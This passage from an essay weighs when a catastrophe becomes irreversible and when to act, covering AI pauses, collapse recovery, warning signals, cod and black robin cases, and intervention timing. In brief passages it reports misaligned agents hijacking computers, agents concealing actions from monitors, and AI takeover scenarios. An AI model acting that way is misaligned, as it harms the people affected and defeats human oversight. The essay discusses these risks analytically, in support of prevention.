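Outsiders can't easily check that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start, and that it disclosed the delay to investors in October, before its shares went on sale. Anthropic also released new models in September and November. The post accepts that the company probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's delay, whatever its length, began after OpenAI had resumed training, so the two pauses did not overlap.

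The White House accord, the Trump administration's agreement with AI companies, is also voluntary. Six companies signed it in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

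If they meet these dates, a fairly uncontroversial measure will have taken about four months to go from signature to minimum standards, which is as long as some companies' lead over their competitors. Binding rules would probably take longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. None of the pauses or agreements tested whether a government could stop a company that wanted to continue, or whether one country could persuade another to stop.

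### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the disagreement about when the point of no return falls comes from uncertainty about how fast AI will progress, whether people will get a clear warning, and whether they can coordinate. Someone who expects slow progress and clear warnings can reasonably wait until companies are about to deploy a dangerous system, but someone who expects fast progress without warning will want to act before anyone trains it. If she also doubts that countries can agree, she may prefer sabotage or a national project, or conclude that only a small chance of success remains.

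Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on how fast AI spreads through the economy, while Amodei focuses more on how fast developers can improve it. Both could be right if laboratories advanced quickly while most businesses changed slowly. The speed of adoption would then determine the deadline for preventing a danger that comes from dependence on AI, but not one that starts inside a laboratory.

The most direct evidence on research speed would be the time between generations of models as AI systems do more of the work. Suppose people now need six months to produce a substantially better model. If AI did nearly all the research and the interval fell to six weeks, Amodei's fear of runaway progress would look much better founded. If it stayed at six months because experiments still took time or chips were scarce, people would have longer to respond. Independent evaluators would need to measure this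 interval, since companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate progress and political reasons to play it down.

The attack on Hugging Face showed that alarming behaviour can appear while people are still able to respond. Amodei named it as one reason his position had hardened. He also warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents might create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If people contained a smaller incident of this kind, few could deny the danger, though there might still be disagreement about what to do.

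A more capable system might hide such behaviour. OpenAI said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while concealing their actions from its monitors. This is reassuring about easy escapes, but less so about difficult ones or future models. Researchers could test evaluators by secretly training faults into some models and seeing how many the evaluators find. If the evaluators missed many, their finding no faults in a real model would be weak evidence that it was safe, and a planner should act earlier.

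Warnings also have to reach people who can act on them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promise to let evaluators into AI companies but reports that the evaluators are not getting the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Companies and governments could make warnings more useful by agreeing beforehand on which findings would stop a training run. Otherwise they may spend the remaining time arguing about whether a finding is serious enough to stop one.

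Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. thezvi asks whether he would want one if every relevant country took part. The answer matters because better verification could persuade someone who fears that others will cheat, but not someone who would oppose a pause even if everyone complied.

Kokotajlo thinks an agreement between the United States and China can't rest on trust, and recommends more research on hardware that would let each check what the other is doing. He expects it to be fairly easy to find out where most of the chips are and whether they are switched on, harder to tell whether they are training a new model or running an existing one, and harder still to do that without exposing state secrets. Tracking needn't cover every chip, as long as the hidden ones are too few to matter.

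Two governments could test how well inspections work before they need them. Each could declare one data centre, let the other monitor it, and secretly break the agreed rules there at a time of its choosing. Detecting the violation within days would make an agreement to halt training more credible, but if detection took months, a cheating country might gain a decisive advantage first. Within the United States, two leading companies could run a simpler test by pausing the same kind of training in the same month and letting the same outside evaluators confirm when each one stopped and restarted.

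## How to judge that a situation can no longer be recovered

People who say it is "too late" to prevent a catastrophe may mean any of four things:

1. This particular actor can no longer prevent it.
2. Nobody can prevent it any longer.
3. Somebody could prevent it, but only at a cost that no one will pay.
4. Nobody can undo it once it has happened.

All four can occur on the Tuesday when the thaw is due at noon. At ten in the morning it is too late for the family, who are four hours' drive away, but a neighbour with a key still has nearly two hours. If the neighbour is away too, the water company could dig up the road and cut off the whole street, though it probably won't do that to save one house. By half past twelve water is running across the floor and nobody can prevent the flood. Builders can replace the floor, but if the water ruins the only copies of the photographs in the cellar,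 they are lost for good.

The right response depends on which claim is true. Someone who can't act herself should look for somebody who can. If the obstacle is cost, she should try to make the remedy cheaper or persuade people to pay for it. If nobody can prevent the event, she should prepare for it. If nobody could undo it afterward, she has a reason to act sooner, while prevention is still possible.

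People often conclude that nobody can do anything when they have shown only that one actor can't, or that acting would be costly. In Kokotajlo's examples of a point of no return before an AI takeover, someone could still cut the power to a data centre, but too few people would agree to it in time. The obstacle is people's willingness, which can change faster than physical limits do. For example, governments that would not restrict ozone-destroying gases in 1974 agreed to do so in 1987.

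### Irreversible changes that do no harm

A child who has learned to read can't go back to seeing a printed word as meaningless shapes, and nobody minds that this change is irreversible. Most of the forest that once covered England will never return to its original state either, but people in England live reasonably comfortably, whatever they think of that loss.

A situation is unrecoverable only if nobody can ever get from it to an acceptable state, so the judgment depends on what counts as acceptable. If recovery required an exact return to the past, almost every large event in history would count as unrecoverable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation might fail, uses a less strict standard, under which survivors of a collapse would not need to recreate today's institutions and technologies to count as having recovered. According to the paper, anyone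 assessing a collapse should specify which functions matter, how much of them people have lost, and how much restoration would be enough.

### Three or four ways to lose the future

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of world that is locked in afterwards: one without people (extinction), one without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or one where civilisation survives in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia).

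The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a different standard in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He asked whether humanity ever reaches *technological maturity*, meaning close to the greatest possible productivity and control over nature, and whether it makes good use of it. His four classes of catastrophe are extinction, permanent stagnation, a mature civilisation that is badly flawed from the start, and a good one that is later ruined. A peaceful society that permanently stopped advancing would count as a catastrophe, even if many of its members were content.

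One of Bostrom's forms of stagnation is an *unrecovered* collapse, which differs slightly from Ord's unrecoverable collapse. Survivors of an unrecovered collapse might be able to rebuild but never do so. In that case, later generations would still have points of intervention, and someone could leave them tools or instructions. Such help would make no difference after an unrecoverable collapse.

Estimates of these risks can look contradictory when they concern different outcomes. In a 2003 book, the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of a collapse of civilisation this century at one in two, while Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe at one in six. Ord explains in the University of Oxford's *WE'RE ALL PLAYING RUSSIAN ROULETTE* that Rees was counting collapses after which "things might pick up". Both estimates could be right if civilisation would recover from most collapses.

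Extinction is the simplest of these outcomes to judge, because it leaves nobody to recover. A collapse is harder to judge, because people might recover even after centuries of hardship. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore requires evidence that something would keep preventing recovery, such as a climate in which nobody could farm. A low estimated chance of recovery is not enough, because it means that permanent loss is likely, not that it has already occurred. The same standard should apply to a dystopia. A government's strength today is weak evidence of its strength in five hundred years unless something stops the usual causes of decline.

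### Would civilisation recover from a collapse?

Luisa Rodriguez studied whether survivors of a catastrophe could stay alive, which is the first condition for recovery. She thinks extinction would become more likely than not only if the catastrophe killed more than 99.999 per cent of people, leaving somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 alive. Survivors could live on food from shops and warehouses while they learned to farm and fish. Many would already know how to farm, because one to two billion people are subsistence farmers. She estimates that repopulating the Earth would take at least 100 to 1,000 people.

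Rodriguez's main argument is that survivors would be scattered. If eight million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all the groups would die out would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, which she acknowledges may make extinction look too unlikely. If there were a 1 in 20 chance of something that would kill every group, such as harvests failing worldwide for many years, the chance of extinction would be at least 1 in 20 however many groups there were.

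Local knowledge could matter as much as the number of survivors. Rodriguez describes European expeditions whose fit, well-equipped members starved in places where the local people lived well. Sir John Franklin's crew died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. A large group of survivors might fail in the same way, and a small group of experienced farmers might do much better.

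Survivors would then have to rebuild. In a second essay, a rough draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez considers a bad case in which their descendants fall back to hunting and gathering. People in several regions invented farming independently once the climate had settled after the last ice age, so she expects the descendants would too. The industrial revolution is less reassuring because it happened only once. Some historians think ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China could have industrialised with better luck. Others think eighteenth-century Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Historians can't settle this from a single case, particularly since British methods spread too quickly for any other country to industrialise on its own.

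Rodriguez expects books, scrap metal and old machines to speed recovery up, and estimates that it would take between 100 and 33,000 years. She then assumes that natural disasters are the only thing that could end humanity in the meantime, at a rate of about 1 in 870,000 a year, and arrives at a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovery. (At 33,000 years the risk comes to nearly 4 per cent, so the lower figure should be about 96.)

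The calculation shows that humanity would have plenty of time to rebuild, but people might not use it to do so. They might fight another war with whatever weapons they had developed by then, or stagnate without industrialising again. Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably wrong. By the time she published it, she had come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

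Fuel may be the largest practical obstacle to recovery, because earlier generations have already burned much of the coal that was easy to reach. According to an essay from the magazine *Aeon*, excerpted by Gizmodo, a society could "maybe" industrialise without fossil fuels, but with extreme difficulty. Metals are less of a problem, since survivors could take them from ruined cities.

Experience of past declines may also help a society recover, but modern societies have little of it. Riris and colleagues combined radiocarbon evidence about ancient populations from 16 regional studies and reported in 2024 that populations that had been through frequent declines tended to recover faster from later ones.

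Haydn Belfield, another researcher on catastrophic risk, has also concluded that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely. He summarised his work in a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on a book by MacAskill. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because these are partly the same arguments, repeated by people who know one another. Rodriguez drew heavily on conversations with Belfield, and MacAskill gave her guidance and feedback on the larger project that included her draft.

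Preparing before a collapse can improve the odds of recovery. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models how much a civilisation recovers after a collapse and how long it takes, and treats both as things people can deliberately change. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, for example, holds more than a million seed samples. A store of knowledge might also help, though survivors would have to find it and might need a long time to understand it. Whether a collapse is recoverable is therefore partly settled before it happens, so preparations have to be made by then.

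### Sorting states by what people can still reach

In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) offer a more precise way to describe how bad a situation is. They picture humanity in a boat on a river. The sunny part of the river stands for acceptable conditions, and the rest is dark. The boat drifts with the current unless people row, and in some places the current is too strong to row against.

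They classify each place by where people could get to from it:

| Region | What people can do from there |
|---|---|
| Shelter | Stop rowing and stay in the sun |
| Glade | Row to a shelter without leaving the sun |
| Lake | Stay in the sun by rowing for ever, or reach a shelter by crossing the dark |
| Backwater | Stay in the sun by rowing for ever, but never reach a shelter |
| Eddy | Return to the sun again and again, but never stay there |
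| Abyss | Return to the sun for a time at most, then remain in the dark |
| Trench | Never return to the sun |

A place is *upstream* if the boat can still reach a shelter from it, and some upstream places are dark. A place is *downstream* if the boat can no longer reach a shelter from it but can still reach a backwater. The shelters, glades, lakes and backwaters together form the viability kernel, where people can stay in the sun indefinitely.

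The scheme separates several losses that "point of no return" usually combines. A boat that leaves the upstream region can never rest safely. When it leaves the downstream region, it also can no longer stay in the sun by constant effort, and once it is in an abyss it will eventually be in the dark for good. By definition a boat can't go back up this sequence, so each loss has its own last point at which it can be prevented. A planner might accept the first loss to avoid the later ones.

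Present conditions are a poor guide to whether a situation can still be recovered. A country in the middle of a famine may still be able to reach good harvests and stable government, while a prosperous one may already be past the point of lasting recovery. A recovery doesn't prove much either, because a relapse may follow. Bostrom's list of existential risks, for example, includes a civilisation that keeps rebuilding and collapsing.

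Heitzig and colleagues also give an example of an irreversible change that people could live with. In their "machine world", humanity controls nature down to the smallest detail and has changed ecosystems so much that they could never again sustain themselves. This is a backwater, where people could live well forever, but only if they never stopped managing nature.

The labels depend on the standard as well as on the facts. Heitzig and colleagues use a simple model in which carbon moves between the sea, land and air, and people can halve the rate at which they take it from the land. With a modest requirement for how much carbon the land must hold, people can reach a shelter from every starting point. If the requirement is higher than the level at which the land settles by itself, the shelter disappears, even though the carbon behaves the same way. Every state is then downstream at best, and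 in some versions every state is in an abyss or a trench.

The regions also depend on the available means, so a new invention can turn a trench into part of the upstream region. Heitzig and colleagues tested their scheme only on very simple models. Nobody can draw the map for a real society, but a planner can still ask whether people could ever safely stop making an effort, whether they could at least stay safe by continuing, and whether they could recover after a failure.

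### Warning signs and their failures

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold, a pattern scientists call *critical slowing down*. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed using this pattern to anticipate sudden changes in lakes, climates and financial markets.

A simple model shows what to look for. Let *x* be a system's distance from its normal state, measured once a month, and let

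*x*(next month) = *a* × *x*(this month) + a random knock

If *a* is 0.5, half of any disturbance is left after a month and about 12 per cent after three. If *a* rises to 0.9, about 73 per cent is left after three months. Each month then resembles the last more closely, which means that *autocorrelation* has risen. New disturbances also add to what is left of the old ones, so *x* varies more. Its variance is the variance of the disturbances divided by 1 − *a*², so it roughly quadruples, from 1.3 to 5.3 times that of the disturbances. Recovery slows further as *a* approaches 1, and at 1 the system no longer returns to normal.

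The signs have performed badly on records from nature. Burthe and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, checked 126 long series of counts of aquatic and marine species for abrupt changes in abundance and for a preceding rise in variance or autocorrelation:

| Result | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and abrupt change | 9% | 13% |
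| Abrupt change without warning | 38% | 40% |
| Warning without abrupt change | 53% | 47% |

False alarms were the most common result, and even when there was an abrupt change, the signs had usually not appeared beforehand. Some of the changes may not have been of the kind that produces slowing down, so this is not a fair test of the theory, but it fairly indicates what a manager could expect from applying the method to ordinary data.

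Looking only at past disasters makes warning signs seem more reliable than they are. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed this in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012) by simulating systems that were not approaching any threshold and picking out the ones that had collapsed by chance. These often showed apparent warnings, because a run of bad luck big enough to cause a collapse also looks like slowing down.

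Even a fairly good signal would mislead people about rare events. Suppose 5 systems in 100 are about to collapse, and a test detects 80 per cent of those but also gives an alarm for 20 per cent of the others. It will produce 4 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so only about one alarm in six will be correct. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety when the danger is a sudden shock, such as a war, which may arrive without any slowing down.

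Using the signs to predict a date is even harder. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated from sea temperatures that a system of Atlantic currents would collapse between 2025 and 2095. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of calculation with different data sets and assumptions, and got dates from 2050 to 8065.

A system may still be recoverable after it crosses a threshold. Huntingford, Ritchie and Clarke (2026) explain in *A simple dynamical system for representing climate tipping points with hysteresis* that a slow system can pass its threshold for a while without changing state. The farther past the threshold it goes, the sooner it must return to avoid the change. Under the rule they cite, an excursion that lasts twice as long can go only a quarter as far. Ice sheets respond slowly, so they have more time than coral reefs.

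If the system changes state, returning to the threshold that triggered the change may not reverse it. Suppose an ice sheet starts to collapse at 2 °C of warming and would regrow only below 1 °C. At 1.5 °C it could be intact or collapsing, depending on whether warming had already reached 2 °C. Scientists call this dependence on past conditions *hysteresis*. To judge whether a loss is recoverable, a planner therefore needs to know both the level that triggers it and the level that would reverse it. Huntingford and colleagues note that scientists have run very few detailed climate simulations in which warming rises and then falls.

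### The cod that were expected back in two years

On 2 July 1992 the Canadian government closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador for a planned two years. About 30,000 people lost their jobs. The stock had shrunk by about 99 per cent since the early 1960s.

Managers had partly misread the decline because trawlers kept catching plenty of fish. George Rose and David Kulka later showed that the remaining cod had crowded together, so catches per hour of fishing, the indicator people trusted most, rose while the stock was collapsing.

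The cod had not recovered after two years, or after ten. The government allowed a small inshore fishery in 1998 and closed it again in 2003, the year Canada's committee on endangered wildlife classed these cod as endangered. The biologist Jeffrey Hutchings had reported in 2000 that many other stocks of cod and similar fish had recovered little, if at all, as long as 15 years after a collapse. Scientists suggested several causes, including continued fishing, hungry seals and a shortage of capelin, the small fish that northern cod eat.

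The cod later began to return, so concluding from this that they were gone for good would also have been wrong. Large winter schools reappeared in 2008 in an area where nobody had seen them for 15 years. In *Northern cod comeback* (2015), Rose and Sherrylynn Rowe estimated that the stock had grown from tens of thousands of tonnes to more than 200,000 within a decade. The government ended the closure in 2024, after 32 years, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, compared with a catch of about 800,000 tonnes in 1968.

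As in the carbon model, whether the cod have recovered depends on the standard. In 2023 government scientists lowered the limit below which they consider the stock critical. By the new limit, the stock had been out of the critical range since 2016, though nobody knew it at the time. Judged against the catches of the 1960s, its condition is still poor. The original mistake was to assume that closing the fishery would be enough, and to set an end date for the closure, when nobody had established what else the fish needed.

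### One breeding female

The black robin is a small bird from the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. In 1976 only seven were left, on a rocky islet where the forest was dying. The New Zealand Wildlife Service moved them to a nearby island where people had planted thousands of trees. By 1980 five birds were left, and only one of the females, whom the staff called Old Blue, was breeding successfully. She was about ten, far older than most robins live to be.

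This was hopeless by the usual rules. The geneticist Ian Franklin proposed that same year that a population needs the equivalent of at least 50 breeding adults to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term. But Don Merton and his team tried something new with these birds, moving Old Blue's eggs to the nests of other species so that she would lay again. Chatham Island warblers couldn't feed the chicks properly, but tomtits raised them well. There were more than 100 robins by 1989 and a few hundred now, all descended from Old Blue and her mate.

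The robin probably could not have recovered with only the methods people had used before. Fostering made recovery possible, but the rescue also nearly left the species dependent on people to save its eggs. Some females laid eggs on the rim of the nest, where they wouldn't hatch, and the team pushed these eggs back in. Massaro and colleagues reported in 2013 that the habit was hereditary and that by 1989 more than half of the females had it. When the team stopped helping, the habit became much rarer.

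The robin's survival shows that a population this small can recover. It doesn't show how often that happens, or that every species can be saved. People tell the story because it ended well. In 1964 the same Wildlife Service moved a handful of bush wrens from an island that rats had invaded to one without rats. The birds died out within a few years, and the species is extinct.

### Giving up too early, or too late

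Giving up too early usually prevents people from finding out that it was a mistake. If the Wildlife Service had left Old Blue alone, the robins would have died out, and people would have taken the extinction as proof that the birds could not have been saved. A failed rescue, on the other hand, leaves a record of wasted money. Lessons drawn from past failures therefore tend to make giving up look wiser than it was.

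In *Points of No Return*, Skrimshire (2009) criticises the assumption that action on climate change is meaningless "unless this happens by this time". He argues that people need reasons for political action that still hold after a threshold has passed. He is right about dangers that come in degrees, since every bit of warming avoided still does some good. His argument is less useful to a rescuer who has only one boat and must choose where to send it.

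Effort spent on a case that is beyond recovery can leave too little to save others in time. In 2009 Liana Joseph, Richard Maloney and Hugh Possingham proposed a way to rank conservation projects in New Zealand: multiply the value of the species by the benefit of the project and its chance of success, then divide by the cost. Suppose a team can fund only one project this year. It could raise one bird species' chance of survival from 0 to 10 per cent, or another's from 50 to 80 per cent. If the two species matter equally and the projects cost the same, helping the second does three times as much good.

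The order can change when the deadlines differ. If the second bird would be just as easy to save in five years, and there will be money then, the team should help the first one now and the second one later. If both need help this year, it should choose the second. Even then, it could store tissue or eggs from the first bird, which might cost very little and give a later team something to work with.

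A planner can guard against both errors by asking four things of anyone who says that a situation is past recovery:

- **Which means have you considered?** "Closing the fishery won't bring the cod back by 1994" is a claim about one remedy. It says nothing about what would happen if people also protected the capelin.
- **What has nobody tried?** Fostering was available before anyone used it on black robins. The person giving the verdict should list such methods and say why each would fail.
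- **How probable is recovery, and to what standard?** A 2 per cent chance may be worth pursuing if the attempt is cheap or the loss would be enormous, but nobody can decide this from the word "impossible".
- **What would change your mind?** For the cod, one answer would have been large schools in places that they had deserted. Somebody then has to keep looking. Scientists went on surveying the northern cod through the years when there was almost nothing to count, and that is how they knew when the fish started to come back.

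## Whether to act at the last point, earlier, or at every point

A planner who has estimated the last point at which she can prevent a catastrophe knows how long she can wait, but not whether she should. She could wait until then and use the time to learn more about the threat, or she could act at once. If the catastrophe depends on several events, she could also try to prevent each one when she can.

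### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974) make an economic case for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They consider wild land that an owner could develop now or leave alone, when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the land as it is. An owner who leaves it alone can still develop it later, but development is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher show that the chance to learn makes preservation worth more than it would otherwise be. They call this extra value *quasi-option value*.

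Suppose a reservoir would be worth 50 to a town but would flood a valley. The valley is equally likely to be worth 20 or 70, and the town will find out which in ten years. The valley is worth 45 on average, so the town would build if it had to make a final decision today. If it waits, it will build if the valley turns out to be worth 20 and keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 70. It would then get either 50 or 70, or 60 on average. That is 10 more than it would get by building today, so the town should wait unless it would lose more than 10 from the delay.

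According to the OECD, the argument applies only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The OECD also notes that the cost of a policy can be irreversible, as when someone invests in a fishing fleet that has no other use. A planner who fears a catastrophe therefore has a reason to wait, because she can't recover what she spends on a threat that turns out not to exist, even though the catastrophe's own irreversibility is a reason to act now.

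Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher also assume the information arrives with time whatever the owner decides. But people often learn only by trying something. NASA crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos because waiting would not have shown how far the spacecraft could push it. In such cases, a small early attempt keeps more options open than doing nothing.

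### How much chance a planner can afford to lose

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a threat is real. Action costs 20 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time if it starts now. A planner who waits will learn for certain whether the threat is real, but her later action will succeed with probability *q* instead.

If the catastrophe would be a loss of 100, acting now has an expected loss of 30. She loses 20 for certain, and the 10 per cent chance that the threat is real and the action fails adds 10. If she waits, she loses nothing when the threat is unreal. When it is real, which has a 50 per cent chance, she loses 20 by acting and a further 100 if the action fails. If the later action works with probability *q*, her expected loss from waiting is 10 + 50(1 − *q*), which is below 30 only if *q* is above 60 per cent.

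If the catastrophe would cost 1,000, the expected cost is 120 for acting now and 10 + 500(1 − *q*) for waiting, so waiting is better only if *q* is above 78 per cent. She can now give up only 2 percentage points of her chance of success in exchange for knowing whether the threat is real, compared with 20 when the loss was smaller.

In general, let *r* be the probability that the threat is real, *c* the cost of action, *L* the loss and *p* the chance that action succeeds now. Waiting is better when

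*p* − *q* < (1 − *r*)/*r* × *c*/*L*

A planner can therefore wait longer when the remedy is expensive or the threat is doubtful. If the threat of losing 1,000 had only a one in ten chance of being real, she could let her chance of success fall from 80 to 62 per cent. For a catastrophe like extinction, where *L* is enormous, she can accept almost no drop in that chance unless the threat is very improbable.

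The example favours waiting because she learns the truth for certain. If her information were right only 80 per cent of the time, whichever way it pointed, and the loss were 100, later action would have to succeed more than 75 per cent of the time, up from 60, for waiting to be the better choice. With a loss of 1,000, waiting for this information would be pointless because it couldn't change her decision. Even after a reassuring result, there would be a one in five chance that the threat was real, and she would still want to spend 20 to avoid losing 1,000.

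A planner who waits until the last feasible point also loses the chance to try again. If each attempt takes two years and has a 60 per cent chance of success, she has time for only one. Starting four years earlier would give her time for up to three and, if their results are independent, raise her chance of success to about 94 per cent.

Useful information may not arrive in time. Ord argues in his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* that people probably won't know when AI will transform the world until it is about to, when only crude responses will be left. He also warns officials against picking whichever date suits them from the range that experts find credible. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year can't plan as if there will be no eruption, even though the experts agree that one is unlikely.

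### Early work and late work

The discussion so far has treated action as a single thing that starts now or later. Most efforts to prevent a catastrophe include many kinds of work, and some kinds stay useful longer than others.

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord gives one main reason to work late, which he calls *nearsightedness*. The further off a threat is, the less people can tell about its form or how to deal with it. Someone might spend ten years making AI safer and then discover that AI wasn't the greatest danger, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the same problem anyway. This is the more hopeful side of Collingridge's dilemma, because people learn more as the danger approaches.

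Other work is worth more if it comes early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more wasted effort. Someone who learns a skill at twenty has longer to use it than someone who learns it at fifty. Money can earn interest, and recruits can find further recruits. Ord thinks an hour spent on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse. Some research also has to go through many stages, each of which must be finished before the next can start. Of these reasons for starting early, Ord is least sure how much this one matters. Such dependence between stages also makes a project's critical path longer than any of its tasks.

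He therefore recommends building general resources first and leaving most specialised work until later, with exceptions such as early research to find out whether a danger is real. He estimates that specialised research done too soon could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could be ten times as valuable now as later. These figures are plausible guesses that nobody has measured.

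This advice depends on how much time is left. When Ord wrote, the median expert in a survey expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and Ord suggested concentrating on preparation for about a decade. That decade is over, and his own median for AI that could take over the world is now 2038. The forecasts concern slightly different things, but if both are about right, about half of the time he was counting on has passed, and by his own reasoning the balance should have moved toward direct work.

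In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) concludes that people should prefer earlier work, all else being equal. This sounds like the opposite view, but he is holding different things equal. He favours earlier work because nobody knows when a risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will be working on these risks later. Suppose ten people work on a danger today and a thousand will in twenty years. One more person adds 10 per cent to today's effort but only 0.1 per cent to the later effort. If the danger comes in five years, only the early work will have helped.

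The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* uses such considerations to model when donors should spend their money. It compares the best schedule the researchers found with spending at a low constant rate. The best schedule did at least 39 per cent better when the median arrival date for AGI was 2030 and the safety problem was of medium difficulty, but only about 1.5 per cent better when the date was 2050 and the problem was hard. Timing therefore mattered more when the deadline was near and money could solve the problem. The researchers favour spending more now, but they admit that the model deals poorly with other people's future research, which was one of Cotton-Barratt's reasons for hurrying.

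A near deadline doesn't rule out slow projects. Ord estimates in *Broad Timelines* that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and that there is a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time. The book therefore keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have without a deadline, so an author should write it if, without a deadline, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project. She would have a one in five chance of regretting the choice, but *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview, calls it a mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret over the one with the most impact.

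Ord thinks governments prepare too little for AI that arrives soon, whereas people who already work on its risks may prepare too little for AI that arrives late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* partly agrees, but finds that efforts to prevent a takeover probably achieve most if AI arrives in two to ten years. Direct work is most effective if AI arrives toward the earlier end of that range. People who prefer slow projects for other purposes might still choose faster ones for preventing a takeover.

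### Stopping just before the end

A few writers have defended deliberately waiting to act until close to the last point. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He takes a *person-affecting* stance, counting only what happens to people who already exist. They will all die without some great advance in medicine, and a delay means more of them die before it comes. Under many of his assumptions, the best policy is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before full deployment.

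About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence would otherwise save everyone alive, a year's delay means that about 0.75 per cent of them die before it arrives. On this rough calculation, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A year spent studying a finished system might easily lower the risk that much, but a year's delay long before the system is finished might not.

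However, the result depends heavily on whom the planner counts. If she includes people who would otherwise be born over the next thousand years, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the year's delay. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances and says that Bostrom comes out mostly in favour of rushing. A pause at the end also requires developers to stop when the system is most valuable to them and their rivals are closest, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A planner who relies on such a pause needs people to arrange it long before it is due to start.

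### Working at every point

The blog post *Every point of intervention* recommends acting at every point instead of saving all effort for the last one. It compares the choice to defending in basketball, where a team can wait near its own basket, which the attackers have to approach, or press them all over the court. Pressing is tiring and leaves the basket less protected, but it gives the attackers many more chances to lose the ball. The post starts from the belief that AGI will kill everyone by default, so its author is less worried about wasting effort than most people would be.

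Suppose a catastrophe needs five events, each with a probability of 0.9. If they are independent, the probability of all five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The post warns against being reassured by this figure, because the events may share a cause. If they always happen together, the probability is 0.9.

It goes on to ask how far people can push the probability down, and argues for working on several events. For independent events the arithmetic is less favourable to this than it first appears. A planner who can make five reductions of 0.1 could take one from each event or all five from the same event:

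| Reductions made | All at one event | One at each event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

She lowers the probability of the catastrophe most by concentrating her reductions on one event. Each reduction lowers it by 0.1 times the product of the other four events' probabilities. If she keeps working on the same event, that product stays at 0.66, so every reduction has the same effect. If she moves to another event, the product now includes the probability she has already reduced, so the next reduction has less effect. For a fixed total reduction, spreading it equally across the events is the worst she can do.

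Spreading reductions across events does better when the first reduction at each event uses little of the budget and later ones use much more. Suppose the first uses 1 unit, the second 2, the third 4, doubling each time. With a budget of 5, she could make one reduction at every event and bring the probability down to 0.33. If she spent the budget on a single event, she could make only two reductions, leaving the probability at 0.46. Making five there would take 31 units. The post gives a reason to expect this pattern. An event such as "a research group gets funding" can happen in several ways, because there are several funders. It may be easy to persuade two of them to refuse and almost impossible to persuade the rest.

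She should also spread her effort if her picture of the chain may be wrong. Suppose she takes the whole 0.5 off the probability of one event, but the catastrophe never needed that event. The other four events are as likely as before, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.66. If she had spread the reduction across all five, it would be 0.41. Spreading is better on average if the chance that her chosen event was unnecessary is more than about 21 per cent. That much doubt about any one link seems reasonable for something as poorly understood as an AI takeover. The probabilities for the three layers of defence against extinction multiply in the same way, and the same two conditions apply to dividing money among the layers.

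When several events share a cause, the post suggests intervening on that cause as well. If governments and researchers both refuse to stop work on AGI, the same funder may be paying both, or the danger may not feel real to either. Changing the shared cause would lower the probability of several events at once, which could be worth far more than five separate efforts.

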